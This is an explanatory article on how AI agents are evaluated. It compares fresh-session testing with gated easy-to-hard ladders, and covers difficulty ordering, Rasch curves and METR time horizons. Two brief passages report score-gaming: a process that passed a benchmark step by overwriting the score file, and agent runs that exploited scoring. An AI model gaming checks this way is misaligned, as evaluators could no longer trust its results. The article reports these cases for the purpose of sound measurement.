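# Testing AI agents on an ordered ladder of harder tasks or on each task alone, and what each shows about the limits of their ability

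## The two protocols and what is meant by a ceiling

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands, editing files or playing a game. Developers, academic groups and government institutes test agents by giving them tasks and checking the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Besides the share of tasks an agent gets right, evaluators often want to know how hard a task can become before the agent stops succeeding. People in the field loosely call this limit the agent's ceiling.

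There are two main ways to look for that limit. In independent evaluation, the agent attempts each task in a fresh session, keeping nothing from other tasks. In curriculum-ordered evaluation, it works through the tasks from easy to hard, usually keeping some experience from earlier tasks. The same agent can reach different ceilings on the same tasks under the two protocols, and one cannot tell from the final number alone how much of it comes from the agent and how much from the procedure.

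The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, runs the actions it outputs and controls which past information it is shown again. A level is one task in a sequence meant to rise in difficulty, and the ladder is the whole sequence. In most agent testing, a reset erases everything that earlier tasks left behind, including conversation, notes and files. In games, the word has a narrower meaning. According to ARC Prize's *Start or reset game instance*, the reset command in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, restarts only the current level if the agent has already acted in it, and otherwise restarts the whole game. The command affects only the game, so the agent may still have its notes from the failed try and be able to use them on the next one.

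### One run under each protocol

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,865 programming problems from real codebases, is a typical example of independent evaluation. Each problem is run in a container, a sealed-off computing environment that holds the codebase with the problem still in it. The agent receives a description of the problem and a list of requirements, and has at most 50 turns to change the code. One group of tests then checks whether the agent has solved the problem, and another checks whether it has broken anything else. The evaluator records a pass or a fail and moves to the next problem with a clean container and an empty conversation. The score is the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

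Since nothing carries over from one problem to the next, the evaluator can run them in any order or at the same time. *No More, No Less* (2026) ran up to 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench simultaneously, each in its own container.

In a curriculum-ordered run, the evaluator opens a session and gives the agent level 1. The agent works until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget, and the evaluator scores the attempt. If the agent passes, it receives level 2 and keeps some or all of its conversation, notes and files from level 1. If it fails, the rules may allow another try. Many ladders end once the tries run out, and the evaluator then counts every higher level as failed, although the agent never saw it. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) follows this pattern, with five-level ladders of professional assignments.

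### Four choices inside a protocol

The two runs differ in at least four ways, and an evaluator can settle each of them separately.

- **Order** is the sequence in which the agent meets the tasks. It may follow difficulty, but it may also follow dates or the way one task depends on another.
- **A gate** is a rule that the agent must pass a level before it may attempt the next.
- **Carry-over** is whatever persists from one task to the next: conversation, notes, files, the state of the environment.
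- **Budget** covers time, turns, computation and money, along with the number of retries. An evaluator can grant it afresh for each task or let the whole ladder draw on one pool.

The order of tasks affects the result only if the agent carries something forward, must pass one task to attempt the next, or works from one budget across tasks, which early ones can use up. Shuffling the problems in *SWE-Bench Pro* would not change what the agent faces in any of them.

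Carry-over and gating are separate choices, and *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses carry-over without a gate. It has 69 chains of 5 to 15 programming jobs. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it version by version from 5.1 to 5.5. Each job starts from the code the agent left after the previous one and has its own budget of two to four hours. The evaluator scores every job, even after an earlier one has earned nothing. The order follows the history of real software, so each job is not guaranteed to be harder than the last.

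Even without a gate, faults carried over from earlier jobs can have some of the same effect. Most of the tests in *Multi-step SWE* check earlier behaviour again alongside the new requirements, so a fault that the agent leaves in place at the second job can make it fail the third.

Experiments also differ in what they carry over from one task to the next. In their long-session experiments, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (*No Reset*, 2026) let the agent keep its conversation and personal files between programming tasks but returned the codebase to a prescribed starting point before each one. On a second set of tasks, which simulate a personal assistant's work on a smartphone, they also let the state of the applications persist.

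The table compares three such designs with the ordinary benchmark. The entries for ARC-AGI-3 draw on the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and on ARC Prize's current testing policy, which allows two harnesses.

| Benchmark | Order | Gate | Carry-over | Budget and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (Deng and colleagues) | Irrelevant | None | None | One attempt of at most 50 turns |
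| No Reset (Froger and colleagues) | Fixed, but not by difficulty | None | Conversation and files; application state on the assistant tasks | One pass through each sequence, with three or five separate repeats |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Fixed, from easier to harder levels | Pass to unlock the next level | Memory and skills throughout; work files and application records within a ladder | One submission per level, or two with feedback after a failure |
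| *ARC-AGI-3* | Fixed; later levels combine earlier lessons | Complete a level to reach the next | Within a game, the model's own notes or its fuller reasoning state, depending on the harness | Level restarts; cut-off at five times the human baseline of actions |

No two rows match, and neighbouring rows differ in more than one column. The tasks also differ between benchmarks. If an agent does well on one benchmark and badly on another, an evaluator therefore cannot tell whether the gate, the memory or the retries caused the difference. To isolate the effect of one choice, the evaluator has to hold the tasks and the other three choices fixed.

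### Two senses of "independent"

"Independent" in "independent evaluation" means that each task starts in a fresh session. This differs from the statistical meaning, in which two results are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other.

When an agent's session persists across tasks, its results can easily stop being statistically independent. Suppose an agent passes each of two tasks half the time. If the results were independent, it would pass both in a quarter of runs. But if it writes a script for the first task and reuses it for the second, it may pass both when the script is sound and fail both when it is faulty, so that it passes both in nearly half of all runs. The average per task is the same in each case, but the results are much more clustered. Froger and colleagues account for this by resampling whole sequences of tasks when they calculate the uncertainty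 in their scores, since treating each task in a session as separate evidence would make the scores look more certain than they are.

Fresh sessions prevent the conversation from one task from affecting the next, but they do not make every task a separate piece of evidence about the agent's ability. Twenty tasks that use the same awkward file format may reveal the same weakness twenty times. The usual statistical models of testing, which psychologists developed for people, assume that answers to different questions are independent once the test-taker's ability is fixed. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that current AI systems systematically violate this assumption because wording, formatting and surrounding context shift their performance in patterned ways. An evaluator who multiplies pass rates across levels therefore needs some justification beyond having cleared the conversation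 between tasks.

### Four things called a ceiling

"Ceiling" has at least four meanings in this area, and they can give four different answers for one agent.

The most generous definition of a ceiling is the hardest task the agent has ever passed. This ceiling depends heavily on the number of attempts. An agent with success probability *p* passes at least once in *K* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so an agent that solves a task only 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of passing it at least once in 20 attempts. The strongest model that Zeng and colleagues tested completed whole chains in 18.5% of its runs, but it completed 31.9% of the chains at least once in four attempts. Repeated failure also does not prove that an agent can never pass a task. For a task with no success in 128 samples, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) gives a 95% upper bound of roughly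 3/128, or 2.3%, on the true success rate.

In the stricter and proper sense, a capability ceiling is the greatest difficulty at which an agent still succeeds at a rate fixed in advance, under stated conditions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with a system whose capability is the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test raises the system's average score but does not change the size of the largest maze it reliably solves. The evaluator must choose the success rate, and the ceiling at 50% success can be much higher than the ceiling at 90%. Which of the two is more correct depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

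In a gated run, the ceiling usually means the stopping level, the last level the agent clears before its first failure. Psychologists have long used the word in a similar way. In a progressive test, the examiner gives items in rising order of difficulty and stops after a set number of errors, when the person is assumed to have reached the ceiling of their ability. Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken (2025) explain in *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests* that one error would be enough if the items formed a perfect scale, on which anyone who fails an item also fails everything harder. Real tests are more lenient because people slip on easy items and guess hard ones correctly. In one part of the Wechsler intelligence test for children, the examiner stops after two consecutive errors, and in another after three. The stopping level therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as the person's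 ability.

Finally, a ceiling can be a plateau, the point at which more resources no longer raise the score. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe a typical levelling-off as models get more time to reason. A plateau needs care, though, because a score can also go flat when the test has no harder tasks left. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score under one harness climbs from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while under another it stays between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The flat line there is mostly a limit of the benchmark. (These percentages are not shares of levels passed: as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out, the score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used.)

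The two protocols naturally produce different kinds of ceiling. Independent evaluation gives a pass rate for each level, which an evaluator can use to find the difficulty that matches a chosen rate. A gated run gives the level at which the agent stopped. Some of the disagreement between published ceilings comes from this difference, separate from any effect of carry-over on the agent.

### What an agent did and what it could do

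All four summarize what happened in some set of runs. Evaluators usually want to go further and infer what the agent is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. This distinction comes from linguistics and psychology, and it guards against both overestimating and underestimating ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who performs well by cheating, without being competent, and one who knows the material but may fail through anxiety. It also criticizes researchers for applying the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, doubting their successes but accepting their failures at face value.

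An agent can pass a test without the skill it is meant to measure, or fail despite having that skill. While testing early versions of their own benchmark for loopholes, Zeng and colleagues found that a background process could pass one step by overwriting the file that held the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot give its answer in the format a test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it favours the right one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a more striking failure of this kind, in a game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With a different harness, GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all six levels.

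Jo and Wilson offer a way to write the problem down. In the simplest model of testing, a score is true ability plus random error, and enough repetitions average the error away. For AI systems they propose more terms:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed performance on task *i* and θᵢ the underlying ability. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the task's wording, r(h) the shift due to settings such as how random the model's output is, and g(c) the shift due to context. Only εᵢ is random noise. If an evaluator repeats the test many times with the same wording, settings and context, the noise shrinks but the other shifts do not.

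Carry-over changes the context *c*. On the fourth level of a ladder, an agent in a continuous session has the conversation and files from the first three levels available, while an agent in a fresh session has none. Their pass rates on that level may differ even with the same model and task, and both rates may be accurate because each measures the agent under different conditions. A claim about what the agent *could* do also requires elicitation, which is the evaluator's effort to find the conditions under which the agent performs best. A failure after little elicitation is weak evidence of inability. The evidence becomes stronger as the evaluator tries better harnesses, larger budgets and more attempts without success, but it never becomes proof.

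### A running example

Take one agent and a ladder of five levels. An evaluator has run the agent on each level in a great many fresh sessions, with the same harness and the same budget every time, and has found these pass rates:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pass rate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The numbers are invented, and they assume enough sessions to make sampling error negligible. The agent's success curve plots them against difficulty. They describe the agent when it starts each level afresh, and do not show how it would do on level 4 if it still had its work from the first three levels. The two protocols will give this agent different ceilings.

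## How levels of difficulty are set, and when the order is real

The five levels of the running example form a ladder because the agent's pass rate falls at every step. An evaluator building a ladder does not have those pass rates yet, so they have to order the tasks some other way. They usually use the time a skilled person needs, the share of people who succeed, the results of other models, a setting in the program that generates the tasks, or the author's judgement. None directly measures how hard a task is for the agent under test.

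### Human time and human success

Setting levels by human working time ties each one to an amount of real work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a computer desktop, compares this measure with how well agents perform. Two annotators timed each task and recorded how long a skilled user would need, and the developers compared these times with the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, with an average score below 0.3. But 44.4% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also hard for the agents, and only 11.1% were easy. The percentages for the short tasks match 4/9 and 1/9, so this group may be very small, and the developers call their cut-offs illustrative.

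Their explanation is plausible, though. In one booking task, a pop-up keeps moving across the screen. A person closes it easily, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. The time a person takes reflects how much work a task involves, but not demands of this kind. It has tracked agents' success more closely on software tasks, where evaluators use it to calculate the time horizons discussed in the next section.

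The share of people who pass a task also depends on who they are and how much they have practised. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents and two students on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The student who was new to the games passed 60% of the tasks in both the running games and the simulation games, such as managing a shop, so the two groups look equally hard. The student who had studied the rules and practised the controls passed 82.5% in the running games and 85% in the simulations. The best agent results were 32.5% in the running games and 15% in the simulations. These figures are rough because only one person was tested at each level of practice, but human success was clearly a poor guide to which group the agents would find harder.

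### The results of other models

Ranking tasks by other models' results avoids the comparison with people. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, pools 72 attempts at each of its 58 tasks, three from each of 24 models. The pooled success rate is 12.5% on the hardest task and above 80% on several of the easiest.

These rates depend on which models are in the pool. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that a ranking should take account of how capable the models are that fail or solve a task, as well as how many do. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological testing. In the simplest version, often called the Rasch model,

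Pr(agent *j* passes task *i*) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

where θⱼ is the agent's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An agent has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. To cover a wide range of ability, Sun and colleagues ran 12 language models of very different sizes on the questions that did not require an agent.

When every model attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model puts the tasks in the same order as their raw pass rates and changes only the spacing between them. The two orders can differ when strong models have tried some tasks and weak models have tried others.

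A shared scale for tasks and agents also shows how much of a benchmark is too hard for the best agent. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests defensive security work, fits a Rasch model to 250 tasks and predicts that on 66 of them its strongest agent would succeed less than half the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 48 to 78 tasks. If no agent solves a task, the results alone cannot show whether it is slightly too hard, far too hard or broken. The units of such a scale also have no meaning in human terms, so *BRIDGE* (2026) ties them to human working time.

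The ranking becomes circular when the models under test also set the order. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) sorts 200 questions into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard ones, using the average success of the same four models it studies. It reports that, on the hard questions, models that behaved consistently were consistently wrong in 52 of 61 cases. This result follows partly from the definition, since a question counts as hard only if the models' average success on it is below 40%.

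Sorting tasks by results can produce a ladder even when the tasks are equally difficult. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 16 tasks, and the evaluator runs each task four times. On average, the agent will pass one task four times, four tasks three times, six tasks twice, four tasks once, and one task never. Sorted by these results, the tasks appear to form a ladder from 100% success down to zero, but new runs would give about 50% at every step. An evaluator should therefore set the order with one set of runs and check it with another, preferably from different models.

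In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) build each round of tasks from a group of agents' results on the previous round. The average score fell from 60.6 to 47.5 over four rounds, but not every agent's score fell at every step. Kimi-K2.6 scored 64.8 in the first round and 66.6 in the second, which was meant to be harder. The share of tasks it fully completed fell from 41% to 32% between the same two rounds, so which round was harder for this agent depends on whether the evaluator gives partial credit.

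Difficulty rankings derived from models may also go out of date. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that as a model improved during training, human difficulty ratings became easier to read from its internal activity, while ratings derived from models became harder to read. This suggests, though only indirectly, that a ranking derived from older models may fit new ones poorly.

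### Puzzle sizes and authors' labels

An evaluator can create as many levels as they want with little effort by changing a generator setting, such as the size of a puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used this method to test reasoning models on four puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks between pegs, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A puzzle in which two sets of *n* checkers swap places takes (*n* + 1)² − 1. At *n* = 10, the disks take 1,023 moves and the checkers take 120, so the same setting can require very different amounts of work. For a third puzzle, which involves stacking blocks, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) finds that solution length grows only in proportion to *n*.

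The problem is worse in the fourth puzzle, where pairs of travellers must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. The original experiments raised the number of pairs but kept a boat that holds three people. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, point out that with that boat the puzzle has no solution beyond five pairs, so nobody could have passed the higher levels. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only, ten times each. It reliably solved versions with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves, and did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. Most of the difficulty came from how few valid routes the small boat left, rather than from the number of pairs.

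Authors can also label difficulty by judgement. *EngTrace* (2025) divides its engineering problems into easy, intermediate and advanced. All eleven models scored lower on the advanced problems than on the easy ones, but the difference was as small as 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and under the main statistical test it was significant for only one model. The length of the reference solution was a better measure of difficulty. Across all the models, each additional step raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

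Models may be no better at judging difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked them to rate tasks from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10. They recognised the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks had little relation to their own success.

Tasks labelled as harder are sometimes easier for a model. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small DeepSeek model answered 4.5% of Swahili questions correctly at one level of difficulty and 35.7% at a higher one. At the higher level, it had almost stopped using Swahili in its reasoning and answers, and it probably scored higher because it had switched to a language it handles better. An order may also arise by accident, as in the web benchmark WebArena, whose tasks run roughly from easy to hard.

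### The Guttman scale

Once there are results, an evaluator can check the order against them. The strictest standard is a Guttman scale, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, on which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. An examiner could therefore stop after one error, and either the stopping level or the number of passes would show exactly which items someone passed.

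Here are invented results for five agents that each attempted five levels once, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Agent C violates the scale by failing level 3 and passing level 4. Given its three passes, a perfect scale would predict success on levels 1 to 3 and failure on levels 4 and 5, which is wrong in two places. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of results that the scale predicts correctly:

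1 − errors / entries = 1 − 2/25 = 0.92

Another method counts the fewest results that would have to change to remove the violation. Here that is one of the 25, which gives 0.96. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.90, but a high value can overstate how well the scale fits, because guessing the most common result at each level, without using any scale, would get 19 of the 25 entries right, or 0.76.

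The violation also has more than one possible explanation. If levels 3 and 4 were swapped, all five agents would fit the order. But if a sixth agent passed only levels 1 to 3, it would fit the original order while agent C would fit the new one, and no order would fit both. The two levels might then require different skills, or one of the agents might have been lucky.

Luck alone often produces violations of the Guttman pattern, even when the order is correct. With the pass rates of the running example, and assuming independent results, the agent fails one of the five levels and passes a later one about 34% of the time. For agents whose results vary between runs, it is more reasonable to require that every agent's pass rate be at least as high on each level as on the next. The Rasch model assumes this. More flexible versions let some tasks separate strong from weak agents more sharply than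 others, so the order of difficulty can differ between agents.

A violation may also come from a faulty task. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, look for questions that do not fit the rest of a benchmark. If two questions measure the same skill, models that do better on one should generally do better on the other. For each pair, they calculate how much of the variation in one question a non-decreasing function of the other can explain, and add a minus sign if the association is negative. A low or negative average for a question can indicate a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguous wording or that it tests something else. The method does not identify the cause, so a person still has to inspect the question.

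### A failure followed by a success

In the experiment behind *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), people moved up a ladder of levels whether or not they had passed the previous one. Thirty-two participants learned simple video games in a brain scanner, and the researchers compared their learning with that of AI models. Each person played six games with nine levels each. A level restarted after every win or loss until 60 seconds had passed, and then the next level began.

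In 24.4% of cases, people moved on without a single win. The share ranged from 7.4% in Zelda, a game about finding a key and a door, to 46.3% in Chase, a game about catching birds. (The total of 1,857 cases is higher than the 1,728 expected from 32 people, six games and nine levels, but using the count in the main text gives nearly the same share, 24.6%.) Later levels introduced new rules and were meant to be harder, but some were easier than the ones before them, for instance because they had a simpler layout or fewer hazards.

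If an agent fails level *k* and then passes level *k* + 1, it may have learned from the failure, or level *k* + 1 may be easier. The results of that one run look the same in either case.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by giving level *k* + 1 to players who have never seen level *k*. If they pass it more often than other newcomers pass level *k*, the levels are in the wrong order. If they pass it less often than players who arrive from level *k*, experience probably helped. Both can be true at once. Testing people this way requires a separate group for each level, because people remember the levels they have played, but an agent needs only a fresh session. In the running example, the agent passes level 3 in 80% of fresh sessions and level 4 in 60%. If it passed level 4 in 85% of runs after failing level 3 and keeping its notes, a wrong order could not explain the improvement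 over 60%.

To compare people with AI models, Botos and colleagues used a rule that a player must win twice in a row to advance. The models played under this rule, and the researchers applied it to the human results afterwards by discarding each person's results after the first level where they fell short. This removes cases where people moved on without a win, but it leaves less data and does not correct the order of the levels. A player stuck on a level that comes too early cannot show whether the next one would have been easier.

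### Size and combination

A level can be harder because it contains more of the same work or because it combines things that earlier levels introduced separately. In Zelda, some later levels require up to three keys instead of one. In others, elves carry the keys and doors and run away, so the player has to combine what they know about keys and doors with the skill of chasing something.

When a level is made harder by combining rules, its difficulty depends heavily on what the agent has already seen. Suppose a level involves two unfamiliar rules. An agent has a 0.6 chance of working out each one within its budget, and a 0.9 chance of completing the level once it knows both. In a fresh session its pass rate is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.32. If it learned one of the rules on an earlier level, the rate is 0.54, and if it learned both, 0.90. The same task is therefore harder for a fresh agent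 than for one that has worked through the ladder. Earlier experience matters less when a level is made harder by having three keys instead of one, because knowing how keys work does not shorten the route to them, although practice may still help. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 also combine earlier lessons, so their difficulty depends on what the agent remembers.

The human results show how much prior knowledge can matter. People needed about 73 steps to win a level for the first time and a median of 32 for each later win on the same level. Part of the difference arises because the first figure includes failed attempts, but players also knew the rules when they repeated a level. The eight AI models needed a median of 45 to 88 steps for a repeated win, largely because many of them replayed their first winning route, including its detours.

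DeepSeek V3.2 won 65% of its levels when its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation and 18% when it could see only past observations and actions. The second condition also turned off the model's reasoning, so the loss of its earlier reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

### Levels that group kinds of demand

Numbered levels do not always form a scale of difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues sort the 34 games of *GameWorld* into a five-level "curriculum" according to the main ability each game requires:

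| Level | Main demand | Games | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic control and timing | 3 | Breakout |
| 2 | Fast reactions | 12 | Flappy Bird |
| 3 | Finding a way through space | 11 | Pac-Man |
| 4 | Symbolic reasoning and strategy | 5 | Minesweeper |
| 5 | Coordination in open-ended worlds | 3 | A Minecraft clone |

The agents made the most progress on levels 4 and 2, and much less on levels 1 and 5. Levels 1 and 5 have only three games each, so a single game could strongly affect their results. But level 1 was clearly not the easiest for these agents, and requiring them to pass it before moving on could have kept them from reaching the strategy games, where they did better. The researchers use the levels to diagnose where agents are weak, which doesn't require the levels to be in order of difficulty.

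To probe the limits of a single agent, Wang and colleagues separate different demands by rating each task from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including precision, scale and how much the right action depends on the current state of the software. The ratings describe the task and do not predict how well an agent will do. An evaluator can raise one rating while controlling the others, which in effect gives a separate ladder for each kind of demand.

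## Scoring each task alone and reading a ceiling from the success curve

An evaluator who runs every task in a fresh session gets a pass rate for each one and then has to derive a ceiling from those rates. In the running example, the evaluator can read the ceiling directly from the table of rates. The agent passes level 4 in 60% of its sessions and level 5 in 30%, so its ceiling at 50% success is level 4. At 80% success, its ceiling is level 3. Real evaluations usually have only a few runs per task, and the tasks are unevenly spaced in difficulty, so evaluators often fit a smooth curve through all the results and read the ceiling from the curve.

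### The logistic curve

The usual curve comes from item response theory and adds a slope to the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The slope, a, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder, and the Rasch model fixes it at 1. On a task one unit harder than the agent's ability, the chance of success is 27% if a = 1 and 5% if a = 3.

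Five pass rates from one agent are too few to estimate both the agent's ability and the difficulty of every level, so the evaluator has to fix the difficulties in advance. The simplest choice is to use the level numbers, which assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount from each level to the next. Maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable, then gives a ≈ 0.99 and θ ≈ 4.29.

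| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rate on the fitted curve | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Solving the formula for b gives the difficulty at any success rate q:

b(q) = θ − ln(q / (1 − q)) / a

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so the ceiling is 4.29. At 80% it is 4.29 − 1.39/0.99, or about 2.9. An evaluator who reports only whole levels would put the 80% ceiling at level 3 from the measured rates and at level 2 from the curve. This example assumes the measured rates are exact, so the curve is slightly wrong. With only six runs per level, though, the measured rates would vary so much by chance that the curve would often be the better guide.

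The fit also assumes local independence, which means that results are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. The probability of a set of results is then the product of the separate probabilities. In the example, an agent that attempts levels 3 and 4 once each passes both with probability 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%.

### METR's time horizon

A level number has meaning only within its own ladder. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

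METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of each task's successful completion times. According to Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

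Before testing an agent, METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and the amount of text the model can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent passed by exploiting the scoring.

METR's original method fits this curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

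Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with log₂ t as the difficulty, β as the slope and α/β as the ability. Each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty. The 50% horizon is the time at which log₂ t = α/β, and the 80% horizon is where log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

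Nguyen and Fithian tested two of the assumptions behind this curve, using results from 26 AI systems. One was that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall, and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AI systems. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. On all twelve measures they used, their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's method did, though the confidence intervals left some comparisons inconclusive.

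They also tested local independence, the assumption that repeated runs are independent given the agent and the task's human time. Under this assumption, an agent's runs on the same task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. An agent may have a strength or weakness on a task that neither its overall ability nor the task's length captures, and this affects every run in the same way. Six runs of one task therefore provide less information about the curve than single runs of six different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve may still be right when the independence assumption is wrong, but an evaluator who counts every run as separate evidence will be too confident in it.

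### When models outgrow the hardest tasks

To locate a ceiling, an evaluator needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as bracketing a model's capabilities. If the agent passes most of the hardest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond them, and the evaluator has to extend the curve past the data.

The running example shows how fragile the estimated ceiling can be when the hardest levels are left out. A curve fitted to only the first three levels puts the 50% ceiling at 4.8, compared with 4.29 when all five are included. If the measured rate on level 3 were 85% instead of 80%, the three-level estimate would rise to 5.9, while the five-level estimate would rise only to 4.33.

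METR was in this position with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the benchmark having few very long tasks left for the model to fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

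The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR (2026) measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals.

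METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. The longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but the scale itself is still uncertain because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

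Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Faisal describes a comparison by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam put the 80% horizon on real-world tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with well-specified goals and automatic scoring.

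The same difficulty appears when researchers restrict how a model may work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model without letting it write out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra still comes close to the top of the test suite, and the estimate of its 50% horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

### Mean success, pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator can summarise an agent's repeated runs of a task in different ways. Mean success is the share of runs that pass. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. For independent runs, pass@k is the 1 − (1 − p)^k given earlier, and pass^k is p^k.

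The running example gives these values for k = 4:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| pass@4 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| pass^4 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

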